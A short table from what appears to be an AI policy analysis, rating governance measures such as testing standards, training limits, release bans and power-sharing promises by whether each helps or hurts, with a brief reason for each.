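| Common standards for testing models | Helps at first | Today's tests are unreliable, so early standards may measure the wrong things |
| A limit on training | Could do either | Leaders may become more willing while inspectors become less able to enforce it |
| A training limit that starts on a trigger | Hurts | Leaders can promise a halt more easily while it seems distant, and the trigger has to exist before the danger does |
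| A ban on releasing dangerous models | Hurts badly after the first release | Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded |
| A promise to share power and benefits | Hurts | A country that expects to win has less reason to make it |
| Conditions for lifting a limit | Helps, if the limit is already in force | Researchers will know more about what makes AI safe |
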